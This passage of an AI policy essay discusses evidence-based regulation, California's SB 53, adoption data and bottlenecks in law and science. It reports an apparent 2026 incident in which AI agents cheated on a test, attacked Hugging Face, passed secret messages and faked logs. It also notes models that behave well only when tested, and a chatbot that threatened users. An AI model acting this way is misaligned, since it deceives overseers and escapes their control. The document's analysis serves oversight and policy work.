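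Responsibility can also go unassigned when several companies are involved. Waymo can examine and change its own software, but a clinic that buys a sepsis warning cannot inspect the model inside it and may not know when the supplier updates it. The clinic can only measure how often the warnings are right. The model's developer cannot foresee every use, so Narayanan and Kapoor do not want developers to carry duties that belong to particular deployments. The sensible answer is for the developer to disclose known weaknesses and changes, the company that builds the product to test it for its purpose, and the clinic to monitor the results. But even this division requires some regulation of models, such as the AI Act's requirement that providers of general-purpose models give documentation to the companies that build on them.

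Sector regulators may also know too little about AI to regulate it. Pascal thinks officials don't need a deep technical understanding, and the Waymo case partly supports this view. Seeing that a car was in a closed lane didn't require studying a neural network. Judging whether a fix will work is much harder. The corrections that followed the May incidents were supposed to keep Waymo's cars out of work zones, but by November the cars were driving into them again. The DMV now has to decide what evidence would show that the next fix works.

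The DMV can learn from seeing the same kind of product repeatedly, provided that the federal government does not override the state's rules. A state labor office that investigates one hiring algorithm a year will find it much harder to keep staff who can tell a good audit from a bad one.

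## Evidence before regulation, and the charge of delay

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to collect more evidence about AI before they restrict it. California requires Waymo to report on how its cars perform, which gives officials a basis for judging them, but frontier developers still decide much of what governments learn about their models. Critics of the proposal reply that industries facing regulation have often asked for more evidence in order to delay it.

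The dispute is hard to follow because "evidence-based policy" can mean two things. It can mean that a government restricts AI only after strong evidence of harm. It can also mean passing some laws now, such as rules on testing and reporting, to produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. These ideas conflict when someone demands strong evidence of harm before adopting a reporting rule, because the government then waits for evidence that only the rule would produce.

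### What the evidence-first researchers propose

Bommasani, Narayanan and 18 other researchers set out the evidence-first position in *Science* in July 2025. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview about the paper, Bommasani says that policy should help produce evidence faster so that a lack of it does not paralyze governments, and acknowledges that people have used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation.

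The *Science* paper accepts evidence other than harm that has already happened. Health officials rely on randomized trials and observational data, while economic officials also accept theoretical forecasts. AI policy has no agreed standard of evidence. The paper still sorts risks by the evidence for them, following the first International AI Safety Report. Scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations were already causing harm. Evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, large effects on jobs and loss of control was only partial in mid-2025, and experts made very different predictions about them. Hacking has since joined the risks already causing harm.

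Four of the paper's proposals would produce new evidence:

- **Testing before release.** Developers would test their own models and also work with outside testers. Both would explain the conditions, such as who paid, how much time and access the testers had, and whether they could publish bad results.
- **Disclosure.** Large developers would have to tell the public, and not only governments, more about their safety practices. Journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice a harm.
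- **Monitoring after release.** A reporting system would collect cases of harm. Nobody had yet settled who must report, what counts as a case or whom to tell.
- **Protection for independent researchers.** To find out whether criminals could misuse a model, researchers often have to get around its safeguards, which breaks the developer's terms of service. A legal "safe harbor" would protect those who act in good faith and disclose problems responsibly.

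### Marginal risk and its baseline

The *Science* paper recommends focusing on marginal risk, which is what AI adds to existing dangers. Hong and colleagues measured it in their laboratory trial by comparing novices who had AI and the internet with novices who had only the internet.

How much risk a new model appears to add depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of novices could complete a dangerous task using a search engine, and that each year's models raise the success rate by two percentage points. A regulator who compares each new model with the last one will see a small increase every time, even though the rate reaches 15% after five years. Comparing every model with the search engine would show that the rate had tripled.

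Marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond that of existing tools, is much less useful for assessing loss of control. A search engine cannot escape from the company that runs it, so there is no existing danger to subtract. Regulators can use the comparison to decide whether AI makes an old crime easier, but not to decide how seriously to take a danger that only AI creates.

### The charge of delay

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, February 2025) made the best-known case against the evidence-first position. Its main target was a 2024 proposal by 17 researchers, who wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. All 17 later co-wrote the *Science* paper.

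Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence about AI is biased, so a government that waits for it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to reveal. When Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also study what they can easily measure. It is fairly easy to train a model not to insult a group of people, but much harder to detect whether it still associates the group with worse jobs or traits. Many tests presented as measures of a model's safety mostly measure its general ability.

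An unprecedented harm leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986, and engineers discounted warnings partly because of that record. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 28% chance of disaster on every flight would survive nine in a row about 5% of the time.

The people producing the evidence are another source of bias. AI researchers are richer than most people, come from a few countries and tend to benefit from new technology. A study of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that they emphasized performance far more often than users' rights or ethical principles. Much of the research also comes from companies that regulation would affect, and most computer science professors in one study had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

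Casper and colleagues then compare AI with tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each case, industry funded doubtful science and insisted that nobody knew enough to act. They remove the subjects from three statements, which makes them hard to tell apart, and ask readers to guess the source of each. One is a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, one is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one is from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about AI.

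People who use similar wording may have different motives. By 1965 many studies had linked smoking to cancer, so those who demanded more proof were ignoring existing evidence. In 2024, by contrast, the worst harms that people feared from AI had not happened. The parallel is stronger when it comes to private knowledge. As the *Science* paper points out, fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change even though they had anticipated severe harm in internal reports. If AI companies know more than regulators do, a standard of proof based on public evidence favors the companies.

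The critique also accuses the 2024 proposal of hiding conflicts of interest. Five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies, including World Labs and Databricks. In October 2024 the proposal added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying what they were. The *Science* paper lists such ties, including Ion Stoica's position as executive chairman of Databricks and Anyscale. Readers should have been told about these ties earlier, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

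### Fifteen ways to get more evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is about process. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

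They propose 15 goals for process regulation. The *Science* paper, published five months later, supports about half.

| Goal | Does the *Science* paper support it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Government institutes that study AI | Yes |
| 2. Registration of frontier models | Not discussed, though the 2024 proposal called for a registry |
| 3. A record of each model's intended uses and basic facts | Not specifically |
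| 4. Risk assessments by the developer | Yes |
| 5. Risk assessments by outsiders | Yes, through incentives |
| 6. Plans for reducing risks | Yes, through disclosure |
| 7. Reports on use and effects after release | Yes |
| 8. Information about security measures | Not discussed |
| 9. Information about computing power | Not discussed |
| 10. A record of shutdown procedures | Not discussed |
| 11. Access to these documents for the public and regulators | Largely |
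| 12. Power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its rivals' | Not discussed |
| 13. Labels on AI-generated content | Not discussed |
| 14. Protection for whistleblowers | Not discussed, but Narayanan and Kapoor support it elsewhere |
| 15. Incident reporting | Yes |

Most of the goals require documents because product liability law can discourage companies from writing down dangers. Lawyers often advise against it, since an engineer's worried email can lose the company a lawsuit. If the law requires every developer to record its risks, and lets courts and the public see the record, a careless developer will look bad beside a careful one, which gives developers a reason to compete on safety. This could work, but a company that has to write a risk assessment can still avoid looking very hard for risks, so outside assessments matter.

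Few governments had done much of this by February 2025. The comparison of seven jurisdictions in Casper and colleagues gives these totals:

| | Fully adopted | Partly adopted | Only proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
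| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Nobody had given courts the power to compare developers' documents. The totals count rules without measuring how well they work, and they leave out state laws. Still, they show that the countries where most frontier developers and some of the best-known safety researchers work had few rules that would produce evidence.

Developers might object that 15 requirements are a heavy burden. Casper and colleagues answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to meet the most demanding ones. Others might fear that reporting rules lead to stricter ones. That would happen only if legislators found the information persuasive, and it is hard to argue that a democracy needs protection from information. The reply is convincing in principle but gives too little attention to the details. A rule that applies above a certain cost or amount of computing power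 will sometimes cover the wrong companies. Casper and colleagues consider the extra paperwork negligible, while the *Science* paper warns against relying entirely on such thresholds.

The two camps are therefore closer than their rhetoric suggests. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor served together in the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The camps disagree mainly about how much the law should compel companies to do. This matters because a company with no legal duty to produce evidence can stop when the evidence starts to hurt it. The *Science* paper would require disclosure but only "incentivize" testing, and Casper and colleagues complain that the 2024 proposal gave regulators no particular role in testing or incident reporting.

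### From a veto to a transparency law

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and maintain a way to shut their models down. Eight members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject the bill, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Newsom vetoed it that September, writing that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

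Newsom applied a standard of proof when he vetoed the bill, even though the bill would itself have produced evidence. Its shutdown requirement went further than paperwork, but it also required annual audits, which are one of the best ways to learn whether a danger is real. Newsom could have asked for a bill that required only the audits.

Instead, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Its three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, were also among the 20 researchers behind the *Science* paper. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), used a broader idea of evidence than the veto had, including historical analysis and simulations as well as empirical research. According to Government Technology, its principles included more transparency, whistleblower protections, reporting of AI's effects after release and thresholds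 for intervention.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, expanded a new bill, SB 53, to follow the report, and announced the change in July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on September 29. Large frontier developers must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, before releasing a new model, a report on its abilities, limits and safety assessments. Every three months they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the state's emergency services office, Cal OES.

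Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Violations can cost up to $1 million each. The law sets no safety standard. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

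*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide, describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose how they do it, and lets the state check. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

### What SB 53 has revealed so far

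The law missed the most important incident of its first year, the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The attackers were OpenAI agents that were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and 700 joined the attack. On August 10, a state emergency official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

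The threshold is high because most kinds of reportable incident involve death or injury. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) includes among them a loss of control that kills or injures someone. According to the National Law Review, the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls. That sounds like what happened at OpenAI, where the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But these agents were taking a test, and Mission Local reports that the duty applies only to incidents outside an evaluation. The law was meant to gather evidence about loss of control, but it excludes the setting where companies are most likely to see it.

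The public learned about the attack because OpenAI disclosed it and let outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research examine it. Their report was valuable, but OpenAI decided what it could cover. The company limited the investigators to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

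California then had to use older powers to get more information. Duball reported in October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that Attorney General Rob Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena. The state sued in November under its general law against unfair business practices. Holtzclaw (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI had not given detailed information about dozens of other incidents either.

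It is hard to name anything else the public has learned because of SB 53. Companies have published safety frameworks, but Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, when most such efforts were voluntary. The state receives incident reports and summaries on internal use, but the law exempts them from public records requests (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). The first anonymized public summary of incidents is due in 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Employees might fill some of the gaps, but late amendments narrowed which of them the law protects (Winshell, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025).

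The attack changed California's politics anyway. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing during training as well as before release, wider incident reporting, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. Alondra Nelson, another co-author of the *Science* paper, was among the advisers.

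Supporters of the evidence-first position can fairly call this a success, since new evidence led a cautious governor to propose much stronger rules within months. Wiener sees it as a harmful delay. He believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. Nobody can know whether audits would have prevented the attack, but they would at least have given outsiders a right to ask what OpenAI knew in May.

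### What reaches regulators in Washington

Federal agencies have no equivalent of SB 53, so they depend heavily on information people volunteer. Anyone can submit a comment when an agency considers a rule or asks for information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests about AI, and used language models to find and classify the sources each comment cited.

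Businesses submitted the most comments of any group but cited relatively little. The table adjusts for the length of the comments.

| Commenter | Sources cited, compared with a business |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society group | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. This is awkward for companies that call for evidence-based policy. It also counts against the theory that industry overwhelms agencies with technical studies, at least through public comments, though companies can also influence policy in other ways, including lobbying and testimony to Congress.

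Commenters of every type cited their own organizations' work, but 38 of the 779 commenters in that analysis accounted for 55% of these self-citations. The 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. About 42% of the research articles that commenters cited had not yet been peer reviewed. Regulators who accept only peer-reviewed work would miss much of the newest research on a fast-changing technology.

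Citation counts are a crude measure of evidence. A company that describes the results of its own unpublished tests may cite nothing and still tell an agency something no academic researcher knows. Tran and colleagues also did not examine how commenters used their sources, and could not test whether the citations influenced regulators. The study supports the modest conclusion that public comments bring agencies plenty of published research but do not make companies reveal what only they know.

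### Could evidence of loss of control arrive in time?

Safety tests are the most obvious source of early evidence about loss of control, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. A misaligned model could therefore pass by behaving well only during tests. As a hypothetical example, suppose a regulator thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 2% if the tests catch 90% of dangerously misaligned models, but only to about 15% if they catch 30%.

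Near misses may be more informative. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were capable enough to escape, but people noticed because they were clumsy. They showed that a developer could unexpectedly lose control of its agents. This is good evidence that containment fails, but weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, because the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to take power. A year with few incidents would also be hard to interpret, since models could be safer or just better at hiding what they do.

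Some of the best evidence may come from inside the companies, such as data on how much of their research AI now does and how often staff have to stop an agent. Ziosi wants California to respond to recursive self-improvement, and the state's proposals would require more openness about automated research. Such data would not reveal whether a model is misaligned, but it could show how quickly the time left to find out is shrinking.

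The *Science* paper suggests that governments decide in advance what they will do if certain evidence appears. People who disagree about whether the evidence will ever come could still agree on the response. For example, a government might decide that if a developer's agents break out of containment, the developer must stop using the underlying model internally until outside investigators finish their work. Someone who expects AI to stay under control would see such a rule as little burden, because they would expect it to rarely apply.

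California's experience shows why the decision has to come first. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May 2026, and the state published its recommendations in November. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass. A bill that passes in 2027 would therefore normally apply from January 2028, about 20 months after OpenAI noticed the activity, though a two-thirds vote could bring it into force sooner. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. A rule already enacted would avoid most of that wait, but legislators would have to choose its trigger before they knew what the next incident looked like. The trigger they chose for SB 53 did not cover an escape during a test.

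## Speeding useful adoption and reforming institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, and they want governments to remove obstacles that keep useful applications from people. The case for this policy is strongest if AI does spread slowly. By late 2026, AI had a huge number of users in the United States, but its effects barely showed up in economic statistics.

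### Many users, few hours

Estimates of adoption differ widely because surveys count different things. In three American surveys from late 2025, described by the technology news site TechInformed, about 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labor force worked for a firm that had adopted AI. The first and last figures are compatible because a company with 50,000 employees counts only once in a survey of firms.

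Narayanan and Kapoor care more about how much people use AI than about how many have tried it. Their Knight Institute essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), who ran the survey, concluded that people had adopted generative AI faster overall than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer was expensive, while trying a chatbot costs little or nothing, and that AI may have spread more slowly than the computer when measured by hours of use.

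The economists have kept the survey going. The table's first three rows come from FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* and the last comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*.

| | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours that AI assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
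| Share of all work hours that AI saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Share of hours that AI assisted in computer and mathematical jobs | 9.2% | 15.1% |

If weekly users work average hours, AI assisted about 15% of their working time in 2024 and 16% in 2026, so most of the growth in AI use came from new users. These new users may use AI lightly, which would hide heavier use by people who started earlier.

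Hours of use are becoming a worse measure, though. The survey measures how long people actively use AI, so an agent that writes code while its user sleeps adds nothing to the total. This matters most in software, where the official figure of 15% could be far below the share of work that AI does.

Use is also spread thinly across jobs. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks have at least half of the people who do them using AI for them. Adoption lags where records are sensitive or mistakes have serious consequences. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, compared with the 61% predicted from the kind of work they do. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the obstacles to adoption lie mostly outside the technology.

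### What has reached output

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The higher figure in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, and such rates vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

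Workers' reported time savings give a rough idea of AI's contribution to productivity. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, savings rose from 1.6% of work hours in early 2025 to 2.2% a year later. If workers turned every saved hour into output, AI would have added about half a percentage point to productivity growth that year, roughly a quarter of the 2.1% total. But some people surely spent the time on something else, and few can say accurately how long a task would have taken without AI.

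In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

So far, AI has raised GDP mainly through spending on AI rather than through gains from using it. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centers had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. The estimate leaves out any productivity gains, which Furman thinks have begun but calls "debatable and not large".

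### When freelance work becomes worth automating

AI can score well on tests of knowledge and reasoning without being able to do a whole paid job. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of which freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents got the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the human's.

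In October 2025 the best agent passed this test on only 2.5% of projects, although comparisons between agents showed steady improvement. The result is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of what agents can do now.

Slow adoption while agents fail at most projects is also a poor guide to how quickly people will adopt them once they improve. Suppose a client pays $40 in total to have an agent attempt a project and a person check the result, and hires a freelancer for $200 if the result is rejected. If the agent's success rate is *s*, the expected cost in dollars is 40 + 200(1 − *s*).

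| Success rate | Expected cost | Compared with hiring a freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $235 | 18% more |
| 20% | $200 | The same |
| 40% | $160 | 20% less |

With these invented costs, trying the agent first makes sense only if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. If the technology improved steadily, almost no clients would adopt the agent until it passed that threshold, and then many would have good reason to switch. Earlier productivity data would not have predicted the switch.

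The index leaves out some obstacles that slow adoption in ordinary jobs. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking with a client, physical work or waiting to see whether something succeeded. The agents also received clear instructions and all the necessary files, which many employees don't get.

### Who sets the pace

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying sepsis software, although the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI changes the world. Even in medicine, individuals have used AI without waiting for their institutions to approve it. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Another survey found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

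The most important adopters in the group's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use their newest models immediately, including to automate their own research. In a survey the group cites, 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week.

The group also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon changed retailing. An official could ask a chatbot for a tariff formula in one sitting and affect world trade. (The group thinks this may have happened in 2025, which the US government denies.)

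Intensity of use is the right measure for wages, prices and living standards. GDP adds up everyone's work, so a few enthusiastic firms cannot raise it much, and a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion has not shortened the hospital's waiting list. Average use is a poor guide to power and danger, because one reckless developer or ministry may be enough to cause harm. The evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the economy but does not address the AI Futures Project's main worry.

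### Policies that help adoption

In his World Bank slides, Narayanan advises governments to "promote diffusion, not innovation". One way is to make the law clearer, as the ESIGN Act of 2000 did for electronic signatures and the 2016 rules did for drones. Both helped a technology spread, which is why the Knight Institute essay calls regulation versus diffusion a false choice. Drones were also getting cheaper and better, so the rules explain only part of the growth that followed.

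Clear rules will not always speed up AI adoption, however. Firms are often unsure who pays when an AI system causes harm, and a clear rule that makes the user pay might persuade some of them not to adopt AI, though it could still be a good rule. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest requiring AI companies to negotiate with publishers under a regulator's supervision. News organizations distrust AI companies and have little bargaining power alone, so much journalism stays out of chatbots or is included on terms the essay considers exploitative.

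Governments can also pay for things that become more valuable as automation increases. Private firms tend to underinvest in them because much of the benefit goes to others:

- **Training.** Equitable Growth reports that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, even compared with people in similar work. Age, education and sex explain little of the difference, so practice may matter more than background, although enthusiasts may simply have started sooner.
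- **Open data.** An AI system can answer questions about local building permits only if the city has put them online in a usable form.
- **Energy.** Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, finds that reliable power, transmission lines and suitable sites now matter as much to AI's expansion as better models and chips.
- **Safety nets.** People who expect help if they lose their jobs have less reason to fear AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would also consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, which AI has harmed.

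Improving the electric grid only partly follows the advice to favor diffusion over innovation, because it would promote both, as the Knight Institute essay acknowledges. A new power line can serve a hospital's AI tools or a frontier developer's next training run. Someone who fears loss of control could therefore support the other three policies and still object to improving the grid.

Subsidies for adoption can also fail. In January 2022 the British government launched Help to Grow: Digital, which offered small businesses half off approved software, up to £5,000. Few businesses took up the offer, and the government closed the program about a year later. The program covered products such as accounting software and predated the boom in generative AI, but the low uptake suggests that price was not what kept most small firms from adopting.

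### Why some countries adopt faster

Narayanan and Kapoor take much of their interest in diffusion from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries gain lasting economic power from a general-purpose technology more by spreading it through many industries than by inventing it or dominating its most glamorous industry.

In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. Ding gives much of the credit to the large number of Americans with ordinary mechanical engineering skills. Japan later excelled at consumer electronics and memory chips without using computers as widely as the United States did.

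This supports spending on community colleges and technical training as well as elite laboratories. But the evidence comes from a few industrial revolutions, and it is hard to separate the effect of engineering education from everything else that made the United States rich. The lesson also assumes that a research lead will not become decisive by itself, which people who hold the superintelligence view dispute.

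### Governments as users

Governments have to decide how quickly to use AI themselves. New York City was too quick to release a chatbot for businesses, and it told them to break the law. The Knight Institute essay concludes that the city evidently hadn't tested it enough. Failures like this reduce trust in government, and people who follow bad official advice may have to pay a fine.

Moving too slowly does harm that is harder to see. People already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare because the rules are so complicated. If the government offers nothing better, private companies will explain the law with little accountability. The law professor Nicholas Bagley blames a "procedure fetish", in which agencies add procedures to appear legitimate and then lose legitimacy because they perform badly.

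A tax agency could avoid both mistakes by starting with a narrow chatbot service. It might write a few thousand questions with known answers, test the chatbot on them, and launch it only for the topics it gets right. Each answer could link to the official rule. The agency could also promise not to penalize anyone who relied on a wrong answer, which would give officials a strong reason to test properly.

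### Cheaper legal work, expensive justice

Legal services show why better AI may not help consumers much without reform. AI can already do a good deal of legal reading and drafting. In *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) distinguish the documents lawyers produce from the outcomes clients want, such as keeping their home or settling a dispute, and identify three bottlenecks between the two.

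The first is regulation. States prohibit people who are not lawyers from giving legal advice, and it is unclear how this applies to AI. Debt collection shows how such rules can keep people from getting help. American debt collectors filed about 4 million lawsuits in 2013, up from 1.7 million in 1993, and more than 70% of defendants lose because they never respond. New York offers defendants a checkbox form, but one box refers to "laches", a legal term for waiting too long to sue. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people with the form and went to court to protect them from prosecution. It won at first, but an appeals court overturned the ruling. A company offering an AI version would face the same legal risk.

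Competition between opponents is another bottleneck. Suppose AI halves the cost of each legal task, and both sides in a lawsuit respond by doing three times as many. Each side's bill rises by half, and neither is any closer to winning. Something like this may have happened when documents became digital. Lawyers could search them faster, but they could also demand far more of them or overwhelm the other side with irrelevant files. Among the largest American companies, average yearly litigation costs in big cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence does not show how much of the increase was due to digitization. The argument does not apply to work without an opponent, such as writing a will.

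Finally, the number of judges is limited. If AI helped a quarter of those defaulting debtors respond, courts would have about 700,000 more contested cases a year. That would be a gain for justice, since many of the suits have no merit, but judges would have to hear them. One scholar expects AI to increase litigation two- to fivefold. The same scholar estimates that moving all of the country's civil legal aid money to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30%.

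Curl and colleagues discuss reforms for each bottleneck, including clearer rules for nonlawyers, neutral experts whom the court appoints, more judges, and AI arbitration for people who freely choose it. Two states have tested looser rules on who may own a law firm or provide legal services:

| | Authorized providers, 2022 | Authorized providers, 2025 | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 19 | 136 | Kept its reforms despite opposition from lawyers |
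| Utah | 39 | 11 | Raised its entry requirements |

Utah tightened its program after lawyers and business groups petitioned against it, even though its regulator had received only 20 complaints. This looks more like protecting existing firms than protecting consumers. But the number of providers does not show whether clients got better results or paid less, which is the study's own standard for judging reform.

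England and Wales went further in 2007 by creating a national board that licenses other bodies to regulate lawyers. Regulators that compete for business should, in theory, find cheaper ways to protect clients, but bodies that grew out of the old professional associations still regulate 90% of the profession. The board has criticized one of these bodies for failing to act properly before a large law firm collapsed.

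AI could also lower the price of legal services by taking over work that lawyers can't bill for. In a 2017 study, lawyers did only 2.3 hours of billable work in an average eight-hour day and collected payment for 1.6. They spent much of the rest finding clients and doing administrative work. Software that handled those tasks would not need permission to practice law.

### When testing becomes the bottleneck

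In science too, speeding up one stage can create a bottleneck at a later one. If AI suggests ten times as many hypotheses but a laboratory can test no more than before, most of them remain untested.

Drug development has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test on patients. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the total falls from 12 years to nine, and even instant discovery would leave eight years of testing.

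Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to explore whether computer simulations could replace some tests. The main difficulty is that someone has to check a simulation against real patients before a regulator can trust it. Regulators could begin with narrow questions, such as which dose to try first, and compare the simulation's predictions with the trial results.

Better organization can speed up clinical trials without any AI. In March 2020 British researchers began the RECOVERY trial of COVID treatments in ordinary hospitals, where they asked busy staff to collect very little data. Within about 100 days the trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Most diseases are harder to study this quickly. Hospitals had thousands of COVID patients at once, and doctors knew within weeks who had survived, whereas a drug that slows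 dementia may take years to show an effect.

Better AI could also ease the bottleneck directly. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI picked better candidates and raised that to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs. So a bottleneck can ease even before legislators reform it.

### When faster adoption adds risk

Some obstacles to adoption are also safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a misaligned system would not gain much power because customers test a product for a long time before trusting it with anything important. A government that persuades hospitals and agencies to adopt AI faster shortens that testing. To be consistent, the program has to speed up the use of AI without speeding up the transfer of authority to it. For example, a benefits office could let AI draft decisions this year but not issue them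 until staff have measured its mistakes.

Wider use of AI can also cause more harm, even when AI is more accurate than people. Suppose an office decides 1,000 claims a month and gets 5% wrong, or 50. With AI, it decides 10,000 a month and gets 2% wrong, or 200. Far more people get an answer, but the staff who hear appeals may have four times as much work, so the office should hire more of them before it expands the service.

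Other harms from adoption appear slowly. Curl and colleagues warn that if AI takes over junior lawyers' tasks, fewer people will gain the experience needed to become good senior lawyers. A profession that depends on experts to check AI's work could therefore run short of them years after adoption seemed successful.

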